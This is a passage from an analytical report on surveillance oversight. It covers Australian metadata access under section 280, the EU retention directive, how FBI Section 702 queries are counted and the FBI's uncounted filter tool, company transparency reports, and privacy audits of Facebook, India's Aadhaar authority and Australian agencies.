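The committee also described how a wide range of agencies could still access a record through the Telecommunications Act after its two-year retention period ended, for as long as the company kept it. Thousands of officers could authorize access, a number the committee called disconcerting. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *‘Metadata law’ review makes key changes* noted that the committee did not propose warrants for metadata, but welcomed its other proposals.

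In this case outsiders had seen the new use, and a committee with standing had judged it, but the committee could only make recommendations. Hastie told the House that the government and the agencies might find some of the proposals difficult, and that the committee accepted this.

The government replied on February 20, 2023, more than two years after the report and after a change of party in power. It accepted all but two of the 22 recommendations. It agreed that section 280(1)(b) gave bodies an "inappropriate means to access telecommunications data" and promised to replace it with a law that would give access only to specified entities, and only where necessary and proportionate (iTnews, *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2023) advised clients that the government had accepted the repeal only in principle, and that companies would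 have to keep fuller records of section 280 disclosures from October 2023.

The record-keeping duty took effect, but paragraph (1)(b) had still not been repealed by April 2025. Parliament then amended the surveillance laws through a bill introduced in August 2025. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 17, 2025-26* describes it as "targeted and confined amendments", short of the wider reform the government had announced. A separate consumer protection bill, which changes the Telecommunications Act, passed the lower house in May 2026. Neither bill's official summary mentions section 280, so this route to the records is very probably still open. The higher threshold has not been adopted either, and Home Affairs still describes the records as available for enforcing any criminal law.

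### How many disclosures, and by which route

Home Affairs and ACMA both publish yearly figures, but Home Affairs counts authorizations, meaning decisions by officers, while ACMA counts disclosures that companies report. The table gives both for 2024–25.

| Legal route | Who can use it | Disclosures (ACMA) | Authorizations (Home Affairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing records, criminal law | Enforcement agencies | 510,013 | 357,864 |
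| Future records | Criminal law-enforcement agencies | 166,375 | 49,482 |
| Existing records, missing persons | Police | 14,717 | 6,507 |
| Existing records, fines and public revenue | Enforcement agencies | 180 | 497 |
| Foreign crime, existing records | Federal police | 77 | 95 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Companies, on their own initiative | 203 | – |
| Section 280 | Bodies with a legal power; enforcement agencies with a warrant | 5,964 | – |

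Section 280 accounts for under 1% of the 697,529 disclosures, or about 16 a day. The section 280 figure includes disclosures to enforcement agencies as well as to everyone else, so off-list bodies received at most that many through the section, assuming the companies reported fully. Some bodies may also have obtained records by asking a listed agency to make the authorization for them. Communications Alliance mentioned this practice, but nobody counts it separately.

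Section 280 is arguably still a minor route to telecom records, but disclosures under it rose by 16.6% in the year, while disclosures for criminal investigations fell by 6.1%. Part of the rise may come from better reporting, because nearly three times as many companies reported to ACMA as in the year before.

The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 89 2014–15* notes that the government presented data retention as a national security measure. In 2024–25, agencies cited terrorism offenses 2,330 times among some 358,000 offenses for which they sought existing records, or about 0.7%. They cited illicit drugs 59,076 times, unlawful entry 38,452 times and theft 29,364 times. These figures exclude ASIO, the domestic security service, whose requests are presumably weighted toward terrorism. Even so, the scheme is used mainly for ordinary policing. The act allowed this from the start, though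 it might surprise a voter who remembered only the government's speeches.

### Europe's "serious crime"

The EU tried the opposite approach, specifying a purpose for the data instead of a list of agencies. Its Data Retention Directive of March 2006, which followed the bombings in Madrid and London, required member states to make phone and internet companies keep much the same kinds of metadata as in Australia for between six months and two years. The data was to be available for investigating, detecting and prosecuting serious crime, "as defined by each Member State in its national law". National law also determined which authorities could have the data and how they had to request it.

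The European Commission evaluated the directive in April 2011, when 22 of the 27 member states had laws in force. Ten defined serious crime by a minimum sentence, the possibility of prison or a list of offenses. Four, including the United Kingdom, referred to serious crime without defining it. The other eight, including France, Italy and Poland, went beyond serious crime and required companies to retain data for all criminal offenses, crime prevention or general reasons of state or public security.

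States also differed in who could use the records. Police had access in every state. Fourteen states also gave access to intelligence services or the military, six to tax or customs authorities and three to border authorities. Eleven states required a judge to approve each request, while in two the only condition seemed to be that the request was in writing.

Differences like these probably help explain why the number of requests varied so much between states. Cyprus reported fewer than 100 a year and Poland more than a million, although Poland had only about fifty times as many people. The states counted requests differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the laws differed.

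A government that used retained data to investigate petty theft was not necessarily breaking EU law. The e-Privacy Directive of 2002 let states make exceptions to the confidentiality of communications for any criminal offense and for public security. The Commission accepted that this permitted the wider uses, and concluded that the 2006 directive had achieved little harmonization. Section 280 similarly permits wider uses of telecom data in Australia, and the 1996 immigration law may yet do the same for Social Security records in the US.

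Australia's law specified who could use telecom records but left the permitted purposes broad. The EU's Data Retention Directive set a purpose that each member state could define for itself. In both cases, an earlier law with looser terms stayed in force alongside the new one. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014.

### The police case for wider access

Police want metadata because it is cheap, quick and often their first lead. Home Affairs says call records can identify a phone's user, show that two people were in touch at a critical moment, or show that someone had no contact with the suspects. Ruling people out this way has some privacy benefit, since it may spare them a search or a phone tap. Police also use metadata in missing-person cases, which few people would oppose.

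Some police also want the records kept for longer. Canada's Bill C-22 would have companies keep metadata for up to a year. Global News reported that Darcy Fleury, the police chief of Thunder Bay, Ontario, told a parliamentary committee this was "a good start" and that two or three years would be ideal. In November 2026 a senior Australian official told Canadian senators that Australia's system for access to online communications relies heavily on co-operation between agencies and companies (Bronskill 2026, *Australian 'lawful access' system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*).

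The evidence for the value of telecom records is weaker than the number of requests would suggest. Home Affairs reports that 2,156 arrests, 1,947 prosecutions and 1,004 convictions in 2024–25 drew on information from phone taps. It publishes no such figures for metadata, although agencies use metadata more than a hundred times as often. There is a decent reason for this, since a lead that clears a suspect or helps to obtain a search warrant does not show up in conviction figures. But outsiders have to take it largely on trust that metadata is useful. In 2023 the government agreed that agencies should record convictions "where practicable".

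The age of the requested records is easier to measure, and most requests are for recent data, which weakens the case for long retention. Communications Alliance found in the official figures for 2016–17 that 79% of requests were for data no more than three months old, and 94% for data no more than a year old. The Commission's evaluation found a similar pattern in Europe, where about 70% of requests were for data up to three months old and 90% for data up to six months old. Police argue, and the Commission largely accepted, that old records are rarely needed, but that the cases that need them tend to be the most serious, such as terrorism, organized crime and series of linked offenses, which take a long time to plan and uncover. These percentages cannot settle that argument because they count all requests equally, however serious the crime.

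Better evidence would compare crime-solving with and without retention. This became possible in Germany when the constitutional court struck down the national retention law in March 2010. In a study for the justice ministry, the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg found no sign that the share of crimes solved had fallen. It also found that Switzerland, which had retention, did not solve systematically more. But the period after the German ruling was short, and overall rates could hide losses in a few kinds of crime, especially online offenses. The study therefore gives reason to doubt large benefits but cannot rule out small ones. The Commission relied mainly on case histories and on governments' own statements that the data was valuable or indispensable. These show that police used the records in serious cases, but not how many of those cases they would have solved anyway.

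All of this evidence concerns police, so access for the bodies that use section 280 has to be justified separately, and for some of them it can be. A coroner who wants a dead person's last calls has about as good a claim as a detective, and an environmental regulator may be pursuing a company that poisons a river. If a body can lawfully demand bank statements, that is also a reason to let it have phone records. One reason to treat the two differently is that no law makes banks record where their customers are throughout the day. Another is that the same paragraph of section 280 lets a council get records to pursue people who put up posters, because its only condition is that some law authorizes the request. The replacement that the government promised in 2023 would have made it possible to give the coroner access and refuse the council.

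## Transparency reports: what they count and what they miss

Australia's two official counts of access to phone records in criminal cases differed by about 150,000 in 2024–25 because they used different units. Neither figure is wrong. Every transparency report depends on choices like this, so to judge one, a reader needs to know what unit it uses, who does the counting, what they leave out, who reads the result and what those readers can do about it.

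The US government has published the number of FBI searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data for every year since 2021, and by 2025 that number had fallen by more than 99%. Meanwhile, Justice Department lawyers found that FBI staff had been using a tool that ran searches that were not counted.

### What counts as one search

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets US agencies make American internet and phone companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Agencies may not target Americans, but they collect Americans' messages to and from targets. They can later search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Agencies have searched this way for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section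 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants to require warrants for these searches.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, publishes the official figures. The law exempted the FBI from this reporting until April 2024, but ODNI declassified the bureau's numbers starting with 2021. In ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI figure is the number of different search terms that belong to a "US person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident or certain American companies and associations. The FBI counts one term if ten agents search for the same email address, but six if one agent looks up a woman's name, passport number, phone number and three email addresses. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans the FBI looked for or how often it searched.

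Some counting rules push the figure up. FBI staff can run many terms together as a "batch job", and if one term out of 50 belongs to an American, the system counts all 50. The FBI does this partly so that its rules on justifying searches cover every term that might need them. Agencies also count terms whose owners they only presume to be American.

The National Security Agency (NSA) uses two other units. For searches of message content, it counts the American identifiers its lawyers have approved, whether or not an analyst uses them. For searches of metadata alone, it counts every search, so looking up one phone number 15 times adds 15. Totals across agencies can therefore mix different units. Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that the government ran more than 13,000 known searches for Americans in 2024. That appears to be the FBI's 5,518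 plus 7,845 terms from the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and it leaves out the NSA's 6,444 metadata searches.

Even neighboring lines of a report can use different units. The FBI may search Section 702 data for material that the government must produce in court cases (discovery). ODNI's summary lists 113 discovery searches for Americans in 2024, and 114 for which FBI staff opened the results. The second number should not exceed the first, so either the units differ or one figure is wrong.

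The FBI does the counting. The employee who runs a search marks whether the term belongs to an American, and Justice Department lawyers review every search marked that way. The lawyers work from logs the FBI sends them each week and have no direct access to the search systems, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

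The FBI's errors in marking searches for Americans are modest. The government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises the program, that the FBI recorded 2,275 searches for Americans in one quarter of 2024. Staff had failed to mark 56 searches for Americans and had marked 261 that were not for Americans, 113 of them deliberately during system tests. On those numbers, the FBI overstated its searches for Americans by about a tenth. Reviewers could calculate this because each of those searches had left a record.

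### Why the figure fell

The FBI's year runs from December to November. All five figures below count each term once.

| Year to November | Search terms for Americans | Change on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | – |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96.0% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52.2% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90.3% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34.3% |

The count of FBI search terms in 2025 was one four-hundredth of the 2021 count. Over those years the FBI changed its counting method, its search system and its requirements for staff, and each change affected the count differently.

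The counting rule had little effect on the trend but a large effect on the 2022 level. ODNI originally reported up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The FBI then began removing duplicates, which lowered the 2021 figure by about 13% and the 2022 figure by about 42%. The fall between the two years is 94% by the old method and 96% by the new one.

The rule on batches matters more for 2021. About 1.9 million of that year's terms came from a few large batches in one investigation, in which the FBI looked for possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure. These searches were arguably meant to protect the people whose details the FBI searched for. Even with those batches left out of the 2021 figure, the 2022 figure is more than 80% lower.

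The search system also changed. FBI searches used to include Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, but now the user has to opt in. An agent who typed the same name for the same reason would have added to the count before the change but not after it. The new default probably explains much of the fall in 2022. The change improved privacy, since the agent no longer saw the messages, but the fall doesn't show that agents became less interested in Americans.

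Later declines probably owe more to changes in behavior. In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the search rules through negligence. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance and banned nearly all searches that look only for evidence of a crime. ODNI credits technical and policy controls along with "individual caution" for the low recent numbers. Witnesses told the Inspector General that fear of discipline and "audit fatigue" were putting some agents off searches they should have run. Readers cannot tell from a falling count how much of the drop is improper searches that the rules prevented and how much is useful searches that nervous agents skipped.

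The number of FBI queries of Americans' data rose 34% in 2025, which ODNI understated by saying it "increased slightly". But nearly all of the increase came from searches that found nothing. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports, from an FBI letter to two senators, that 38% of the searches returned any data in 2024 and only 28% in 2025, which works out at about 2,100 searches in each year. ODNI argues that an empty result can be useful, for instance by showing that someone who shares a name with a suspect is a different person.

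Discovery searches for Americans rose from 113 to 1,081. If the FBI's total includes them, they account for about half of its increase. Growth in the FBI's data is unlikely to be the cause. The program's foreign targets grew by a fifth, to 349,823, but the FBI receives data on only a small share of them, and that share fell. I calculate from ODNI's percentages that the FBI held data on roughly 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025.

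### The searches nobody counted

These figures depend on the FBI's systems recording a search as a search. In August 2024, according to the Brennan Center, Justice Department lawyers learned of an FBI tool that ran searches without recording them as searches.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how this "advanced filter function" worked. A user picked an FBI case file or a target's account from a menu or through a search bar. The tool then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and, at least in the menu version, how often each one appeared. Selecting a participant brought up that person's communications.

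One can reasonably argue that this was only sorting. An agent who may read a target's entire correspondence can already read every message in it from an American, and grouping one correspondent's messages reveals nothing the agent couldn't find by scrolling. But the rules on searches exist because picking out one American is different from studying a foreigner. They require the agent to have and record a specific reason for the search. A tool that lists a target's contacts and lets the agent choose one makes it very easy to pick out an American.

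In February 2025, after the court ordered the government to investigate, the Justice Department reported that selecting a participant ran a new search of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. It also said it had no historical data to judge whether those searches had met the legal standard. The FBI switched the tool off at the department's direction and promised that, if it ever turned the tool back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules.

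On March 18, 2025, the court approved the program for another year. It discussed the filter in less than a page and said that the FBI "seems to be improving". Of the 4,732 searches for Americans that Justice Department lawyers had reviewed since the 2024 law, only 31 (0.66%) broke the search standard. But the lawyers reviewed searches that FBI staff had recorded as searches for Americans, so the rate can't be used to judge the filter.

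The FBI probably did search for far fewer Americans in 2024 than before. To cancel the whole fall, its staff would have had to use the filter to pick out some 51,600 additional American accounts, nearly five for every target in the bureau's data, which seems unlikely. The actual number is much less certain, because 5,000 additional accounts, fewer than one for every two targets, would have nearly doubled the 2024 figure. If agents already had the tool in earlier years, those figures are too low as well. Switching it off may also have pushed some agents back to ordinary searches, which would raise the 2025 count without any extra searching. The Brennan Center calls the true number for 2024 "likely unknowable", and the Justice Department's account of the missing data gives little reason to disagree.

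The public learned about the filter from the court's opinion, not from the statistics. ODNI published the opinion on September 12, 2025, 178 days after the court issued it. The accompanying announcement, ODNI (2025), mentioned the FBI's improving compliance but not the filter. By then ODNI had already published the figure of 5,518 for 2024, three months after the Justice Department told the court that the filter had been running searches. The 2026 edition repeats the figure and explains the FBI's counting method over several pages, but it also does not mention the filter.

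### The opinion of March 2026

On March 17, 2026 the court renewed its approval for another year, in an opinion that remains secret. Outsiders know about it only from press reports, lawmakers and the government's talking points. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), one person familiar with the ruling said that the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times had reported that the court found that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American turns the search into a search for that American, and ordered the agencies to rebuild their tools. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm this. In the unclassified talking points it obtained, the government said only that its approach to certain "technical capabilities" could "present deficiencies".

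If the press reports are right, the problem went beyond the tool that the FBI had switched off. The Brennan Center concluded from them that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. If so, the 2025 figures of all three agencies are incomplete too. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting, says that the FBI had turned a rebuilt version of its original filter back on. It also reports that the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit its filtering tools, according to a written question from Senator Alex Padilla.

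The law that required audits of FBI searches also set a deadline for declassifying the court's significant opinions. ODNI describes it as a 180-day limit on the declassification review. Critics count from the day of the ruling, which puts the deadline at September 13, 2026. Jay Clayton, who heads ODNI, is responsible for both the review and the release, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

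In July, Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the deadline. Clayton said only that the government was working hard on it. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to both men in October, asking them to explain the delay by November 6 and to name the officials responsible. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer WIRED's questions.

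The privacy group EPIC, which had also sued over the voter-citizenship system, asked ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on October 7. ODNI agreed to handle the request quickly but then did not reply to two further messages. EPIC sued on November 24. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the opinion was still unpublished four days later.

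In 2025 ODNI released the opinion two days before the deadline. In 2026 lawmakers had a direct use for the text, because Congress was debating whether to renew the law itself, which lapsed in June while collection continued under the court's approval. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read the ruling, told colleagues that it would change their view. Members of Congress can read the classified version, but voters cannot, and members cannot repeat its details in a public debate.

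### The government's account

The government's case starts with a 94% drop in searches for Americans since 2022, reported in the fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (March 2026). The fact sheet adds that the Justice Department and the FBI's internal auditors review every search, and that 98.9% comply with the rules. The Inspector General, an independent official, also found that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier seemed to have stopped.

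The fact sheet's compliance rate covers only searches "FBI-identified" as involving Americans. Reviewing all of those searches is a serious commitment and probably did catch and deter misuse, but it cannot catch searches that the FBI has not identified as involving Americans. The fact sheet could have reported an equally high rate in the same words while the filter was running.

The government also argues that the searches are worthwhile. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) notes in its 2026 report that the searches collect no new communications, and that agencies use them to find victims of foreign hackers and rule out false leads. Its main example is a potentially imminent attack that the FBI disrupted in 2023. The suspect, an American, had already researched specific infrastructure sites, and the FBI first searched Section 702 data for him less than a month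 before it stopped him.

ODNI's figures for 2025 give some support to the point about victims. The FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the American concerned and 3,934 for Americans who were targets or subjects of an investigation. That leaves about 2,700, more than a third of the total. Some of these were test searches or cases where the user was unsure of the purpose, but the published figures do not show what the rest were for. The FBI only began tracking these categories in January 2025.

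The critics' main point, that an unknown number of searches go unrecorded, can hold even if searches are valuable and staff follow the rules on nearly all the searches they record. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the government's internal reviews are working, as the government thinks they are. The Brennan Center thinks the second filter shows that they are not, and wants agents to get a court order before they read an American's messages.

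### Companies that count

Phone and internet companies also publish transparency reports. Because companies keep their own records of government demands, their reports could in principle be used to check the agencies' figures.

Christopher Parsons studied telecom companies' reports in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*. The Canadian companies had no common standard. Each chose its own categories and way of counting, so readers could not reliably compare companies or add up a national total. *How transparent are transparency reports?* (2023), by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, compared large technology companies' reports with the Santa Clara Principles, a standard that civil society groups wrote for online platforms. The reports fell short of the standard and were still hard to compare with one another.

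US law lets companies report national security demands only in ranges, such as 0 to 499. A company that received no orders would report the same range as one that received 499, and nobody could check ODNI's totals by adding up the ranges.

Company figures can be much more useful when a regulator requires a single format. In Australia, only the companies' reports to ACMA gave the number of disclosures made under section 280, a route around the main access rules. The companies had their own records and different interests from Home Affairs, whose method left these disclosures out.

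Companies hand over a foreign target's messages once, and they can count that. Agents then use the messages inside the FBI's systems, where only the FBI keeps records, so a second count by the companies would not have caught the FBI's filter. An operator that lets outsiders use its data is in a similar position to the phone companies if it sends outsiders copies, and to the FBI if outsiders have to work on its own machines.

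### What the published figures achieved

Legislators who wanted a warrant rule cited the 3.4 million searches of 2021, but an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. ODNI had at first volunteered a single number, and the law that passed without the amendment made reporting compulsory for the FBI. The bureau must now also report how many searches it ran in batches, how many were meant to protect the person concerned and how many concerned someone under investigation. In 2026 the administration cited a fall in the same count to argue for renewing the law without new limits.

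The official count also gave critics a standard for judging the filter, which would otherwise have been a technical matter between the FBI and its lawyers. ODNI had defined the unit counted as a term used to search the raw data, and the Justice Department found that selecting a participant in the filter searched that data. Each selection of a new American account therefore belonged in the total, and the Brennan Center could say which published numbers were incomplete and why.

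No one could have found the filter from the statistics, though, because the FBI compiled them from records that left it out. Justice Department lawyers found it, and the court made them keep investigating until they could explain what it did. The court could also refuse to approve the program or order changes to it, which readers of ODNI's statistics cannot do.

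## Privacy audits: who chooses the question and who acts on the answer

Justice Department lawyers discovered the FBI's uncounted searches by learning how a tool worked, which the published totals could not have shown. A privacy audit should let outsiders examine a system in a similar way. How much an auditor sees depends on who wrote the questions and what the auditor can demand, and a critical report has an effect only if someone acts on it.

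The four audits in this table differ on most of these points.

| What the auditor examined | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the auditor works from | What follows a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's privacy program, under a 2012 US order | Facebook | Mostly Facebook | Managers' statements about their controls, and tests of those controls | The regulator can ask questions or go to court |
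| India's Aadhaar authority | The public | The state auditor | The authority's records and answers | Advice, in a report to the president |
| Australian agencies' access to phone records | The public | The ombudsman, under a statute | Samples of case files, interviews, internal policies | Recommendations, and another inspection |
| Hiring software in New York City | The employer or the software vendor | The city, but employers judge whether they are covered | Results for past applicants | Nothing, if the employer publishes them |

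### How Facebook passed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of consumer privacy, finalized an order against Facebook in August 2012. The order barred the company from misleading users about privacy and required a privacy program that an outside professional would assess every two years. FTC officials called these assessments audits. One enforcement lawyer predicted that each might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

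Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. PwC's report on the two years to February 11, 2017 concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the report.

The FTC (2019) later alleged that throughout those two years, Facebook gave outside apps data about their users' friends, even if those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings. Facebook had promised in April 2014 to stop, but the FTC alleged that it continued until at least June 2018. One app, a personality quiz, had already taken data from about 87 million profiles and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC was assessing. CBS News could not tell from the redacted report whether the executives had told PwC.

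Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explained how a company could pass in these circumstances. Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, had both chosen a form of review called attestation. In an attestation, a company's managers write assertions about their own privacy program and choose the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the program works as the managers described it, and signs an opinion saying so.

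In an audit in the ordinary sense, the auditor supplies the criteria. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* similarly distinguishes measuring a company against criteria fixed in advance from attestation, which certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. Gray cites a security specialist's example in which an assessor checks whether a company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to open an account with a weak password. Another specialist compared attestation to letting high jumpers design their own bar.

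Accountants classify attestation as a kind of audit, so the officials who promised audits were not exactly wrong. Gray also thinks that an attestation with detailed enough criteria would look very much like an audit. On that view, the companies' choice of criteria mattered more than the form of the review. The accounting profession had a detailed set of privacy principles, but Google and Facebook used their own checklists.

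Google's description of its privacy program had seven points, including that the program was written and that particular employees worked on it. Facebook's program rested on nine assertions and 61 controls, according to Facebook's letter to the FTC (2015). PwC tested the controls, but most of the detail is blacked out in the public versions of its reports.

Gray found no sign of a data-flow map in either company's assessments. Such a map records where personal information comes from, which systems it passes through and who receives it, which makes it the obvious tool for detecting mission creep. An assessor checking that Facebook trains its staff and reviews its risks every year might never come across the flow of friends' data to thousands of outside developers, but seeing it on a map would at least have given the assessor a reason to ask why.

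Gray worked from redacted reports, so the redactions may have hidden some of what she found missing. She had also moved from the FTC to DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. But the FTC's changes in 2019 suggest that it had come to share her main criticism.

The FTC had already noticed one gap, and in June 2015 it asked Facebook to have PwC verify in detail how the assessment had covered each company Facebook had bought in the previous two years. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC explained that the order covered Facebook, Inc., so the firm had left out acquired businesses that still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. The names are blacked out in the released letters, but Facebook's purchases in that period included WhatsApp.

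The question may have helped, since Facebook added a control for acquisitions in 2015, but in 2017 the FTC had to ask for clarification on the same subject again.

The FTC could also punish a company for a poor assessment. In 2017 it accused Upromise, which was already under an FTC privacy order, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. But its commissioners disagreed about how much a good report should protect a company. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Edelman found judges reasoning similarly about harassment policies. If Ohlhausen's view had prevailed, Facebook could have used PwC's reports as a defense.

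### A stricter order, and a dispute over who can act on it

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new 20-year order, which the FTC's commissioners approved by three votes to two. Facebook still proposes and pays the assessor, but the FTC can now reject or remove that assessor. Assessors must do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. The order forbids Facebook to mislead assessors, who report every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The privacy program explicitly covers WhatsApp and Instagram.

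The first assessment under these terms covered the six months from October 25, 2020. It ran to more than 230 pages and identified "gaps and weaknesses", as Facebook (2021) acknowledged in its covering letter. The company said it had rebuilt its privacy program from scratch and had predicted that more work would be needed. It also quoted the assessor's view that the "key foundational elements" were in place.

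That is a fair defense, and it weakens the comparison with PwC's reports, because a six-month-old program would naturally have gaps. But the same company paid for both reviews, and the critical one came after the FTC gained a say in who did the work and how. This suggests that payment alone does not decide the result.

The public learned little from Facebook's redacted privacy assessment. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, reported that Facebook sought the redactions, the FTC granted them, and they were too extensive for anyone to judge whether the company was complying.

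The FTC could read the full text and used it. IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data* reports that in May 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to begin tightening the order against Meta, formerly Facebook. They cited the assessor's findings and argued that the breadth and significance of the gaps posed "substantial risks to the public". Among other changes, they proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

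Meta responded that the FTC had no power to reopen the settlement. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* rejected this argument in January 2025. Meta had also gone to court, and the appeals court reportedly sent the case back to the trial judge for another look (Perlman, 2025, *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*).

In April 2026 the government argued that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November, three and a half years after the FTC proposed to act on the assessor's findings, Meta was still disputing the agency's power to do so. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over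 the settlement.

A state court moved faster at the end, though on conduct that was more than ten years old. In September 2026, in a case about Cambridge Analytica, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection laws more than 43 million times. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury identified 26 willful lies. Some concerned the outside investigation of app developers that Facebook had announced after the scandal to reassure people.

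The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Meta says it will appeal. Its lawyers had told the jury that the state's evidence was outdated and that five years of work had turned up only one other breach.

### India's state auditor and the Aadhaar partners

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) examines government bodies and reports to the president under Article 151 of the constitution. An agency under audit neither hires the auditor nor writes the criteria. The CAG's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), which became public in 2022, covers UIDAI, the authority that issues Aadhaar numbers, over the five financial years to March 2019.

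UIDAI runs the central database, while its partners operate the fingerprint readers. A bank or ration shop that checks someone's identity is a "requesting entity", and it connects to the database through another firm, an "authentication service agency". UIDAI's 2016 regulations require these partners to have their information systems audited every year. They also require UIDAI to verify a partner's infrastructure and technical support before appointing it.

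The auditor found that UIDAI had not carried out those verifications. UIDAI's monitoring of partners' systems was so poor that it "could not confirm compliance to its own regulations". It had not ensured that partners were audited annually or that the software on their devices could not store people's biometrics. A leaked fingerprint is worse than a leaked password because nobody can change it, and a shop that keeps a copy can misuse it without UIDAI's computers recording it.

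The safeguard on Aadhaar's partners was itself an audit, and it took another auditor to discover that nobody was enforcing it. That auditor sensibly recommended that UIDAI audit every partner itself, or appoint someone to do so, within a three-year cycle, and consider suspending partners that missed their annual audit. Suspension would be binding in a way few other safeguards in this area are, because a partner that UIDAI disconnects cannot check anyone's identity. UIDAI agreed to the recommendations at a meeting on October 14, 2020, but the auditor had only advised it to "consider" suspension and cannot impose it.

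State auditors also bring their own priorities. Six of the 17 findings in the summary concern fees, contracts and grants, including a postage discount of about 300 million rupees that UIDAI failed to claim. Another of the six is that UIDAI, contrary to its own regulations, did not charge banks, phone companies and other agencies for authentication until March 2019. The auditor objected to the lost revenue, but the finding also matters for privacy, because free checks must have made it easier for private companies to build Aadhaar into their routines when its use was spreading fastest.

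The auditor found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019 and had issued numbers to different people with the same biometric data. In 2018–19 residents paid to correct faulty biometrics some 22 million times, although the auditor did not think they were to blame for the poor quality of the originals. UIDAI had no system for analyzing why authentication failed, so it could not tell how many failures involved impostors and how many involved people entitled to their rations.

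The auditor was independent, but its information was incomplete and out of date. It updated its statistics to March 2021 only as far as UIDAI supplied them. Its report came out three years after the end of the period it examined, and in that time the government opened Aadhaar to new users through the 2019 act and the 2020 rules. The auditor was also judging only whether UIDAI followed its regulations. Parliament and the courts were responsible for deciding whether those regulations should have let so many organizations use Aadhaar.

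### An ombudsman who comes back every year

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects every agency that can obtain phone records under the main access law. Its inspectors choose which files to read and can order officers to answer questions, and agencies must give them information despite any other law, with penalties for refusing. Inspectors rarely need to use these powers because agencies generally cooperate.

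This matters more for phone records than for phone taps, because the police authorize their own access to phone records. The inspectors read the request and the authorizing officer's notes, and ask whether these documents would satisfy a reasonable person that the access was necessary and the intrusion on privacy proportionate.

*Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance*, by the ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2025), covers inspections of 22 agencies in 2024–25. At eight of them, including the police forces of New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and the Northern Territory, the records did not show that access was consistent with the law. The access may still have been lawful, since an officer may have had a good reason and failed to record it, but an inspector cannot tell that case from one in which the officer had no reason.

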